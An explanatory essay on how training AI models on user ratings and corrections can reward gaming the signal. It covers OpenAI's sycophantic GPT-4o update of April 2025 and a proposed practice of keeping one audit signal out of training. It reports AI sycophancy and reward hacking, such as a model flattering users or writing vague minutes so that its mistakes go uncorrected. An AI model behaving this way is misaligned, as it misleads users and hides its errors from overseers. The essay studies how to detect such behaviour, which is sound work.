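Training on approval has mostly taught the chatbot to stop contradicting people. Users approve of 69.5% of its answers, up from 62.5%, but the share of wrong answers rises from 20% to 35%. The rating also becomes less informative, as the share of approved answers that are correct falls from 90% to 72%. A company whose audit found the ratings fairly reliable before training would be wrong to assume that they still are.

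Other signals can fail in the same way. A model trained to reduce corrections to meeting minutes might write "the team discussed next steps", which is too vague for the host to correct. A train model trained to avoid the lean alarm might drive slowly even on straight track. More generally, a system that can influence its sensors or users can improve the signal without making better predictions.

In the Alexa experiment described earlier, the trained signal probably only exaggerated a real improvement.

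### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a more serious case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

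OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals assess, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful in many cases, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The other changes involved fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

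An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It describes training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the company's general practice, whereas the later account presents this reward signal as new in the update. Neither account includes measurements, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Because several changes happened at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

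Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

The user trial could only be a weak check. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people enjoy flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that uses those ratings. The expert testers weren't judging their own satisfaction in the same way, which may be why they noticed something the trial didn't reveal.

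OpenAI monitored the release for two days and by Sunday, April 27, had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so a few days of poor behaviour could affect many conversations.

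Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and block releases for bad behaviour even when user trials look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because we don't understand all the ways it can go wrong. Liu and colleagues' finding that some users praise a chatbot for answering harmful requests supports his concern. But leaving out all ratings would also discard many genuine reports of mistakes, so there is a stronger argument for not relying on ratings both to train a model and to test it.

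### Keeping one signal out of training

The practical rule is to keep at least one signal out of training and compare it with the trained signal over time. For example, the company that produces meeting minutes could train on users' corrections and have people audit 400 randomly chosen summaries a month, without using the results for training:

| Month | Correction rate (used in training) | Faulty summaries in the audit (kept out) |
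|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 8% | 9% |
| 4 | 6% | 12% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% |

Both figures fall at first, which suggests that the summaries are improving. Then the correction rate keeps falling while the audit finds more mistakes. With samples of this size, the rise from 9% to 12% in month 4 could be chance, but a rise to 14% probably isn't. The company should then stop training on corrections and read some of the faulty summaries that nobody corrected.

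The signal kept out of training has to be a different kind of measurement, not just different data. Suppose a chatbot company trains on ratings from 90% of its users and sets aside those from the other 10%. If the chatbot learns to flatter the first group, the second group will probably like the flattery too, and both ratings will rise. Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI planned to use, may be a better training target than immediate ratings, but it stops being an independent check once a model trains on it.

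A signal can also become a target without entering the training data. If engineers build 20 versions of the minutes software and release the one with the lowest correction rate, they select for that signal. Suppose all 20 versions have a true correction rate of 12%, and the company tests each on 1,000 summaries. The best version will appear to have a rate of about 10% by luck alone. Testing the winner again on new summaries removes this error. Retesting doesn't help if the winner got fewer corrections because its mistakes are harder to notice, so the company should also keep the audit out of the choice between versions, or use a separate audit for the final decision.

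### What the rule costs

A signal kept out of training can't improve the model, and it is often the most accurate one available. Suppose the minutes company has 20,000 useful corrections and also audits 4,800 summaries a year. If the avoidable part of its error rate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, leaving out the audits makes that part about 11% larger, say 4.5 percentage points instead of 4. With a million corrections, leaving them out would make almost no difference, so the rule most affects small companies with little other data.

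The loss is greater if the reserved signal contains information that the others lack. Auditors who read the transcript can find omissions that no host has noticed, and a model trained only on hosts' corrections won't learn to avoid those omissions. After a year, a company could start using the audit results for training and switch to a new kind of audit, such as asking participants a week after a meeting which tasks they had agreed to do. It couldn't then compare the new results with the old ones unless it ran both audits together for a while.

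Acting on a warning also makes the signal somewhat less independent. If the company finds in month 5 that its summaries have become worse, it will change the training and check whether the audit results improve. After several attempts, it may produce a version that scores well because it suits these auditors and their instructions. It then needs a second reserved signal, or new auditors with different instructions, to find out whether the summaries are better.
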